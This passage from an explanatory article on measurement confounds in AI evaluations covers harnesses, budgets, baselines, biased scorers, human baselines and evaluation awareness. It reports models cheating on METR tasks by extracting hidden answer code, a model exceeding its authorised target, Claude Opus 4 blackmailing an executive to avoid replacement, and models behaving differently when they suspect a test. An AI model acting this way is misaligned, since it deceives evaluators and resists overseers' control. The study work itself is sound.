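The effect of the harness depends on the effort level. A larger budget doesn't explain the gap, since the Provider Adapter run was cheaper at every level. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column may be due to chance. Its testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which all twelve of these runs exceeded. If earlier models had to stay under the cap, the budget also confounds any comparison between them and Astra.

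News reports often set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. The gap splits into two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2

The 54.9 points are the difference between the models in the Standard harness. The other 37.2 come from changing the harness and effort. As in the refusal example, changing the factors in a different order could give a different split, but calculating it would require Sol's score in the Provider Adapter harness, which ARC Prize's results for Astra don't include.

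OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests on the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The leaderboard uses a different set of games, which ARC Prize considers easier, so the 38.3% can't simply stand in for a missing leaderboard score.

### The case for each harness

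ARC Prize argues that a shared minimal interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The Decoder reports a result that supports keeping harnesses simple. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score evidently owed a lot to the people who built the harness.

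This is a good reason to reject harnesses written for particular games, but a weaker objection to the Provider Adapter, because remembering one's own reasoning helps with almost any long task and reveals nothing about a game's rules.

OpenAI complained that the official harness took away Sol's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Sol had access to recent moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI retains its models' reasoning both in training and in its products. With the two settings on, Sol also used a sixth as many output tokens.

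OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point in the same direction. Neither organisation reports a score with only retained reasoning or only compaction switched on, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed.

An identical interface can therefore disadvantage some models more than others. A model trained to write thorough notes loses little when the harness deletes its reasoning, while one that relies on hidden reasoning loses a lot. But if each company supplies its own adapter, a gap between two companies' scores reflects the quality of both their models and their memory software. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with clear labels.

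### Tokens, time and attempts

Models tested under the same time limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every agent eight hours per task, but Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

Whether a researcher should equalise token use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Training partly determines how much a model writes, so forcing two models to use the same number of tokens may remove part of the difference under study. But somebody who pays by the token needs to know what each model can do for the same money. A researcher can serve both purposes by reporting scores at several token budgets.

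Budgets matter especially when someone claims that a team of AI agents works better than one agent. Suppose one agent uses 20,000 tokens and solves 30% of a set of similar problems, while a team of five such agents, each with 20,000 tokens, solves 80%. Five independent attempts by the single agent would include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a program can check which answer is right, the team has done slightly worse than one agent that tries five times. A fair baseline would have the team's total of 100,000 tokens, either for five separate attempts or for one long one.

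### Memory and processors

When a model only answers questions, the computer that runs the test rarely affects the score. But an agent that writes and runs programs can fail because the computer has too little memory or processing power.

The AI company Anthropic ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The strictest setting stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

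The extra resources reduced failures caused by the computer system and let the agents use methods that had been impossible before. Between the strict limit and three times that limit, system failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that avoided a system failure would have failed anyway. Above three times the limit, system failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agents could use the new methods.

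One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of standard software, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Tight limits therefore favour AI models that use little memory, and generous limits favour those that use heavy tools, so the memory limit can change the difference between two models' scores as well as the scores themselves.

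The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software repair test, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of gaps below 3 points on such tests unless the settings are known to match. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels are about the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's calibration method, and agents taking the test now run out of time or crash less often.

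### Baselines that took a worse test

A researcher who has invented a training method usually puts much more work into testing the new model than the old one. If the old model's score is too low as a result, the method will look better than it is.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers from 2025 that reported large gains in mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. In most of the papers, the model's score before training was well below the one its developers or independent testers had published. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other tests. Likely reasons for the low pre-training scores include poor prompts, unsuitable settings, answers cut off too early, and software that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format.

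*Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test, from about 49% to about 71%, even when the rewards used in training were random. But other researchers measured 64.3% for the same model before this training, which would reduce the gain to about 7 points.

This correction is also flawed, because it takes the two scores from different test setups. A better setup might raise the trained model's score too. The 21-point gain could also be real under a poor prompt but mostly vanish under a good one, if training mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. To find out, someone has to run both models in both setups, which is why Chandak and colleagues want researchers to release their trained models and individual answers.

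Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested models before and after training in a single setup. They first measured how much test conditions affected scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, where each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores varied by up to 15 points between repeated runs that differed only in their random numbers. Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8.

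Even the choice of testing software may change the gap between two models' scores. One DeepSeek model scored 26.6% in two programs, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. The DeepSeek model's lead was therefore 4.4 points in the first program and 8.9 in the second, but each score averages only three runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, with settings tuned for that model. These are three of the reinforcement-learning results that start from the same small DeepSeek model. The intervals follow from the published standard deviations and cover only the variation between runs:

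| Model | Average score | Gain over starting model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 | −4.6 to 5.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 2.6 | −3.0 to 8.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 | 3.2 to 13.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. When the models were tested in a common setup, the Open-RS models' scores were not clearly different from those of the model they started with, but DeepScaleR still showed an improvement.

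Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models. A method called Oat-Zero raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on another mathematics test, a gain of about 15 points. But Qwen's developers had also released a version trained to follow instructions, which most people would use, and it scored 82.9%, 3.5 points higher than Oat-Zero.

Changing the test questions can affect the result just as much. A related method, LIMR, raised the same base model's score by 10 points on the 2024 competition but lowered it by about 1 point on the 2025 competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such results as a sign that the methods have adapted to the older test.

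*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that researchers often give the trained model a larger budget than the baseline. It also argues that training can turn "I don't know" into confident answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions, 50 of them correctly, and leaves 30 blank. After training, it guesses at those 30 and gets 6 right. Its score rises from 50% to 56% even though it is no better at mathematics, and its wrong answers rise from 20 to 44. If wrong answers lost points, the trained model could score lower than the baseline.

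### How to count cheating

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

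| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Every row covers the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Another estimate, over 270 hours, is more than twenty times as long. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

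Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If cheating had been impossible, the model would have scored somewhere between these two figures. The first rule assumes that it would have failed all 20 tasks it cheated on, and the second assumes that it would have solved them all.

Excluding the 20 tasks on which the model cheated gives 50/80, or 62.5%. This is a sound compromise only if those tasks are otherwise like the rest, and a model may well cheat most on tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

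If the question is instead how often a model will do the work as the user requested, cheating counts as a failure whether or not the model could have done the task without cheating. But undetected cheating is still scored as a success, so a model that hides its cheating better will get a higher score. A comparison between two models therefore needs equally thorough checks on both. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

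### Scorers that err more in one arm

A program or AI model that marks answers correctly 90% of the time can still produce a false gap between test conditions. Many researchers now use such scorers and defend the choice by reporting overall accuracy, which doesn't rule out this error.

Suppose a researcher asks a model about films that were never made. One group of 100 prompts is neutral and another 100 put pressure on the model to give an answer. In each group the model invents facts in 20 answers, so pressure has no effect. The scorer catches all of the inventions, but it also wrongly flags some of the harmless answers:

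| | Neutral | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Reported rate of invention | 24% | 36% |

The scorer has marked 180 of the 200 answers correctly, yet the study reports that pressure increases invention by 12 points.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. In one arm, let *p* be the true rate of invention, *α* the share of harmless answers that the scorer flags, and *β* the share of inventions that it misses. The reported rate exceeds the true one by

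*b* = *α*(1 − *p*) − *βp*

and the error in the difference between two arms is the difference between their values of *b*. In the example, *b* is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 points for the neutral prompts and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 for the others.

A comparison can still be wrong when the scorer's error rates are the same in both arms. If the scorer misclassifies 10% of each kind of answer, true rates of 20% and 60% are measured as 26% and 58%, so a gap of 40 points appears to be 32.

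Crayton tested six models on questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. The scorer, which flags fabrications in the answers, had an overall F1 of 0.916 in a balanced sample. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fabrications that are flagged. But the scorer wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless answers to one type of prompt and 33.3% of those to another. These rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, and a test across all six prompt types didn't show a significant difference (p = 0.11).

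A paired check gives better evidence. Crayton had a second language model score the answers to several follow-up prompts in 300 matched cases. By the original scorer's marks, the models invented facts 9.3 points more often after a user expressed confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. By the second scorer's marks, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The original scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction with both scorers.

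No human marked these answers, so the 2.3-point figure may be wrong. A third language model produced the same figure, but models can make the same mistakes. Still, the exercise shows that two plausible scorers can disagree about an effect much more than a good overall score would suggest.

Correcting the rates by formula may not help. When Crayton applied measured error rates to one of the other comparisons, the corrected effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The interval was wide because 48 answers per prompt type were too few to estimate the errors precisely. Re-marking a sample of matched answers from both arms is more useful. The sample should be typical of the study. On a sample that deliberately included difficult answers, the scorer's F1 was only 0.669.

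### Human baselines

A claim of "better than humans" is a comparison with people who took the test under particular conditions. Psychologists who study animals have long had to worry about the effects of test conditions. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Animal-AI Environment* that a test of spatial memory in rats should rule out smells that lead to the food and allow for differences in motivation. Earlier practice in similar mazes would also confound a test of navigation.

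ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games in ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), participants received no instructions and had one attempt at each game. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A few made little effort and moved quickly from game to game, often giving up on the harder ones. This made sense given the incentives, since a hard game paid no more than an easy one. Better pay for hard games might have produced a higher human score.

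The human baseline is also more demanding because, for each level, it is the median number of actions among only the people who finished. Suppose six of ten players finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100 actions, for a median of 50. If the other four would have needed more than 100, the median for all ten would have been 90. An AI that needs 70 actions would then do worse than the official baseline but better than the median player.

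For the same reason, ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean an average person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester scored 48%. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the official baseline on 96% of levels, so its advantage doesn't depend on a lenient baseline.

The instructions and practice that people receive also vary between tests. For the previous version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a short tutorial on the interface before the first task. Any difference between human results on the two versions therefore reflects the preparation as well as the difficulty of the puzzles. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which uses similar puzzles, changed the pay, entry requirements and recruitment website during the study, and excluded people who had ignored the instructions.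 If the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, excluding them makes sense, but the same rule should then apply to the AI, for example by excluding answers in which it refused to take part.

ARC Prize tries to give people and machines the same procedure, but neither its Provider Adapter nor its Standard harness quite does so. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is the closer match. The Standard harness lets the model keep written notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. Because the human testers had no such help, ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

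### Identical conditions and best conditions

A researcher can test both arms with the same settings or test each with the settings that suit it best. Identical settings make it clear what has been held equal, but the chosen values may favour one arm. For example, the temperature at which one model performs best may make another produce rambling output. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model and then keeping it fixed across tests.

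Comparing models at their best settings is fair only if both receive the same amount of tuning. Suppose 11 temperatures are equally good for a model, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 11 runs, one at each temperature, will be about 8 points above the model's true average by luck alone. A researcher who reports that best score for the new model but runs the baseline once, at its default temperature, will therefore find a gap of about 8 points even if the two models are equally good. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and measuring the final scores on another removes that advantage.

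The best test condition also depends on who will use the result. A company choosing an assistant needs scores with the product's ordinary safeguards on, while someone who wants to know the worst a model could do needs scores without them. METR received both the finished Sol model and a version with safeguards removed. Comparing a score from one condition with a score from the other can mislead. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new safety test, while Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its target 48% of the time. The gap measures an improvement in the model only if Astra also ran without safeguards.

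Researchers should report scores for each test condition when the condition changes which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks with little memory and 60% with plenty, and agent B solves 55% either way. A company should choose B if its machines have little memory and A if they have plenty. Averaging the scores would give both agents 55%, so neither kind of company could tell which agent to choose.

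## Comparing a model's behaviour across test and deployment settings

Companies test a model to learn how it will behave once people are using it. Suppose the assistant in the refusal example refuses 90% of the harmful requests in the company's test set, but only 70% of the harmful requests in live conversations. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The assistant may recognise the test and refuse more often because of it. But the two sets of requests usually differ in many other ways:

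| Property | Typical test prompt | Typical user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Multiple choice or a fixed template | Free text |
| Topic | Chosen to cover a subject or a risk | Whatever the user needs |
| Length | One self-contained question | Anything from a few words to a long conversation |
| Tools | None, or simulated ones | Real files, programs and websites |
| Stakes | Often a dramatic dilemma | Mostly routine work |

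Any of these could explain the 20-point gap. For example, users may phrase harmful requests more vaguely than test writers do, and the assistant might answer those vague requests in a test as well.

Experiments that keep the task fixed can still change several things at once. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in an "evaluation" framing and a "real-world" framing. The evaluation framing made the model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, with little consistent gain in accuracy. But that framing also had a careful tone and included a request to show the work, while the real-world framing included an instruction to give only the answer. Even a model that couldn't recognise tests would therefore probably have written more under the evaluation framing.

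### Does a probe detect the test or its format?

Some researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations instead of its answers. They use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of those activations. They usually train the probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. If it can distinguish the two, they conclude that the model represents the difference between a test and real use.

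Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that such a probe might only be detecting multiple-choice questions. To find out, she varied context and format separately, in a factorial design with four sets of prompts. The ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot, and another AI model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. For free-text test prompts, she used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The last two columns show how often each probe classed the prompts as tests:

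| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free text | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use, free text | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe was trained on only the first and last rows, where context and format always change together. It classed 94.5% of the reformatted user prompts as tests and none of the MuTual lines. Changing the format therefore shifted the share classed as tests by more than 94 percentage points in either context, while changing the context shifted it by at most 4.3.

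Devbunova ruled out some other explanations. Benchmark questions were originally longer than user prompts (a median of 248 characters against 113), so she selected user prompts with a matching spread of lengths. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect on the probe. Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included answers, but removing these made the probe more likely to classify the questions as tests.

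The paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the correct label. It classified only 7.2% of the reformatted user prompts as tests. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the difference in context if its training data separate context from format.

However, context still varies with the source of the text in the paired design. Every ordinary prompt comes from ShareGPT, and every test prompt comes from one of four benchmarks. A probe could score well by learning which topics ShareGPT users tend to ask about, since the rewriting would leave those topics in place. The perfect result on MuTual makes this more likely. The first line of a dialogue doesn't include the test's question, so it is hard to see what could mark it as part of a test other than its resemblance to other MuTual lines.

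A better check would use sources that the probe had never seen. Devbunova tried two such sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist of harmful requests. Neither probe classed any of the 920 benchmark prompts as a test. This suggests that even the paired probe hadn't learned a general concept of being in a test, though the model may also be unable to tell that a plainly worded harmful request comes from a benchmark.

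Devbunova acknowledges that she studied one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used only linear probes, and had to use imperfect substitutes for some kinds of prompt. She claims that the standard probes are poor evidence for evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

### Thirty-six ways to describe a test

Even when the tasks are identical, researchers have to choose how to tell the model whether it is in a test or in real use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much this choice matters. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, then paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing to make 36 pairs. The task text was identical throughout.

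For each pair, he subtracted a model's average activations under the deployment framing from its average activations under the evaluation framing, which gave a direction in the space of activations. He then took 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment, and measured how well this direction separated the two kinds. The score is how far the AUROC is from 0.5, where the AUROC is the probability that a random testing prompt lies further along the direction than a random deployment prompt. A score of 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. Like earlier researchers, he used the best score from any layer of the model.

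Those researchers had wanted to know whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël's answer depended on the framing. The following results are for four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, in billions of parameters. The evaluation framing, a trial monitored by human supervisors, is the same in every row:

| Deployment framing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
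| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would report that awareness grows with model size, while one using the last would report that it shrinks. Part of the reason may be that each framing combines several factors. For example, subtracting the private chat from the monitored trial measures the difference between a public and a private conversation as well as the difference between a test and real use.

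Correlations across four models are very imprecise. If size had no relation to the score, a correlation at least as strong as 0.94 would still occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.82 about 18%. Noël checked whether the trends were noise from the choice of test prompts by calculating them separately on two halves of the 400 prompts. The two halves agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 after adjustment for the smaller samples. Each framing therefore has a stable trend across these four models, but another four might show a different one.

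Noël also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the design. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. A larger part came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings put the models in different orders. The reliability of a comparison between models is then

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/*k* + σ²_mi/*n* + σ²_r/*kn*)

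where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf the interaction of model and framing, σ²_mi the interaction of model and test prompts, and σ²_r the remainder. The researcher uses *k* framing pairs and *n* sets of test prompts. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores always rank the models in the same way.

With one framing pair and one set of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because they don't reduce σ²_mf. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore prioritize adding framings.

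The figure of 0.8% applies to this experiment, not to evaluation awareness in general. Noël designed the framings himself, and with a less varied set, differences between the models would have accounted for a larger share of the variance. The four models also come from one family and have at most 7 billion parameters, so they may not differ much. Repeating the experiment on two other families again gave both positive and negative correlations, but the reliability of a single framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263.

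Noël defends his framings by noting that the results of two published studies with opposite conclusions about size both fall within his range. This is weak support, because his 36 correlations run from −0.99 to 0.94 and almost any published result would fall between them. Asking several research teams to write framings independently would provide better evidence.

The 400 test prompts also have a problem, because the ones labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions while the deployment ones are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then built directions with the test and deployment labels randomly swapped, so that the directions could carry no information about tests. They still reached between 70% and 116% of the scores published in one earlier study. A score well above zero therefore needs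 to be compared with the score of a meaningless direction on the same prompts.

These results don't show that current models fail to recognise tests. The 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report that Anthropic released with the model, says the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. If the comparison doesn't control well for format and wording, some of this apparent ability may reflect those differences rather than recognition of a test.

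### Running real tasks in a test environment

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* argues that contrived tests are unlikely to give enough confidence about how a model behaves in the real world, and that researchers need to observe it in fully realistic settings. To make a test more realistic, they first have to know which features reveal that it is a test. The model may be reacting to the task, such as an invitation to sabotage research, or to the environment, such as a simulated user who doesn't sound like a person.

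The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated these by using its own staff's work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from logs of AISI researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model summarised the task in each log, and the researchers ran the same tasks again in their test environment. There, another model played the user and invented the results of every tool call. This gave them three kinds of transcript:

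| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff logs | Ordinary work | Real |
| Re-runs of the staff's tasks | Ordinary work | Simulated |
| Safety tests | Research that the model could sabotage | Simulated |

The first two differ mainly in environment, and the last two mainly in task. When models saw a staff log beside a re-run and had to choose which came from an evaluation, most did worse than chance, and the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. But the models could still identify the sabotage tests, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, and the models were recognising the tests from the task.

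The company in the refusal example could use this method to split its 20-point gap. Suppose it runs the harmful requests from live conversations through its test environment, and the assistant refuses 74% of them. The environment then accounts for 74 − 70 = 4 points of the gap, and the choice of requests accounts for the other 90 − 74 = 16. Most of the gap would remain even if the test environment were fully realistic. This split assumes that a replay preserves everything that matters about the original conversation, which may not hold for long ones.

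AISI's comparison has a few confounds of its own. Summaries lose details, so the tasks in the re-runs differ slightly from the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the staff logs, but each model judged its own re-runs, so Opus 4.5 Preview could have reached 62% partly by noticing that a different model had written the logs. AISI also has no transcripts of sabotage tasks in a real environment, and the ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal whether small flaws in the simulation arouse suspicion only when the task is already suspicious.

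It may be impossible to remove every sign of a test from the task, because companies probably don't yet give models such sensitive work. Souly and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour in the tests could still be representative, because if a company one day used the model for the same sensitive tasks, it would have the same reason to suspect a test. But that argument requires the mix of tasks to be the same in both settings.

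AISI found no confirmed sabotage in its tests of four models. It also counted how often the models mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so its difference from the Claude models may reflect only what AISI could see.

The measured rate of suspicion also depends on how researchers count attempts. The model that ran the test could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again if the tested model became suspicious. Suppose the tested model mentions a test in the first two attempts but not in the third. Its rate of suspicion is 0% if researchers count only the last attempt, 67% if they average over attempts, and 100% if they count any mention. AISI reports these three measures separately.

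### Grouping runs by what the model wrote

It is harder to find out whether recognising a test changes what a model *does*. In Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, AI models worked as email agents at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

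In one version, Anthropic added a notice to the system prompt. It stated that the model was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and told it to consider which before going on. Claude Opus 4 went through this version 500 times:

| What the model wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was in a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
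| No conclusion | 13.8% | – |

Anthropic used the same prompt in every run and didn't decide in which runs the model would conclude that the situation was real. The reasoning that led the model to its conclusion could also have affected its behaviour, so the difference of about 49 points in the blackmail rate may not be due to that belief alone.

Suppose the model begins with careful reasoning in half of the 500 runs and hasty reasoning in the other half. It blackmails in 4% of careful runs and 60% of hasty runs, whatever it writes about its situation. When it reasons carefully, it also notices more of the scenario's oddities, so it concludes that the scenario is a test in 90% of careful runs, compared with 30% of hasty ones. The 300 runs in which it calls the scenario a test then include 9 + 45 = 54 cases of blackmail, or 18%. The 200 runs in which it calls the scenario real include 1 +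 105 = 106, or 53%. The gap is 35 points, even though the model's conclusion has no effect on whether it blackmails.

The causal order could also be reversed if a model already heading towards blackmail writes that the situation is real as part of its justification. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions, and says it can't be sure of any conclusion about the model's "true beliefs".

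The same data allow a sounder comparison, between runs with and without the notice, because Anthropic controlled which runs included it. The percentages imply 59 cases of blackmail in the "real" runs and 21 in the "evaluation" runs, so the overall rate with the notice was between 16% and 30%, depending on the 69 runs without a conclusion. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96% when its goals also conflicted with the company's. If nothing else in the prompt changed, the notice lowered the rate by at least 56 percentage points.

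This is strong evidence that the notice matters, but the notice both suggests that the scenario may be a test and tells the model to stop and deliberate. To separate these effects, Anthropic could add a control notice of the same length that asks the model to deliberate about something else, such as which department the emails come from.

Researchers sometimes deal with evaluation awareness by excluding runs in which the model mentions being tested. In one set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts without such statements, and acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. This is a reasonable way to choose examples, but a misbehaviour rate calculated from only these runs would describe a group selected by the model's own statements. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to report full results from its blackmail scenarios because,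 according to the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model often said it was in a test and had probably recognised the other scenarios as tests too.

### Changing the signal inside the model

Researchers can avoid self-selection by controlling how strongly the model senses that it is being tested in each run. One technique is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs. Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

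Steering solves the problem of self-sorting, but the vector may change more than the model's sense of being in a test. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that some of Anthropic's vectors came from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real. A model might treat fiction differently from a test, so such a vector could affect behaviour by changing the model's sense of being in either one. Pushing the activations hard enough in any direction may also disrupt a model's safety training.

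Researchers add random vectors as a control for general disruption. If a random vector of the same length raises misbehaviour just as much, the chosen vector has no special effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends matching the vectors by how much they change the model's output overall, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. A paraphrase used as a control should match the size of the edit under study for a similar reason.

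A random control still can't show whether the chosen vector affects behaviour directly or through awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direct effect in QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and in three versions of another model. They compared the sentences that mention a test with all the others in the same pieces of reasoning, and found the neurons whose activity differed most.

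They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to 5,000 random neurons with the same spread across layers had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention. This is weak evidence that awareness of a test causes refusals, because the refusal rate fell even in runs that hadn't mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that the model's written statements about being tested explain only 4% to 10% of the decrease. They also found that the selected neurons directly push the model towards refusing. When they repeated the intervention but preserved this push, about half of the lost refusals returned, even though the model still rarely mentioned tests.

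So about half of the apparent effect of awareness on refusals came from a confounding factor in the intervention. If the shares are additive, roughly 40% of the decrease remains after also subtracting the share due to written statements. Unwritten awareness could explain the remainder, but so could other functions of the same 5,000 neurons.

Feng and colleagues also used a probe to check whether awareness of being tested that the model did not write down had fallen. When they held 30,000 neurons fixed, the probe's score fell by 1.98 before the model had written anything, but holding 30,000 randomly chosen neurons fixed lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop may therefore come from general disruption. The probe also comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the source of Noël's 400 prompts, so it may be sensitive to format as well as to signs of a test.

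### When several changes go live together

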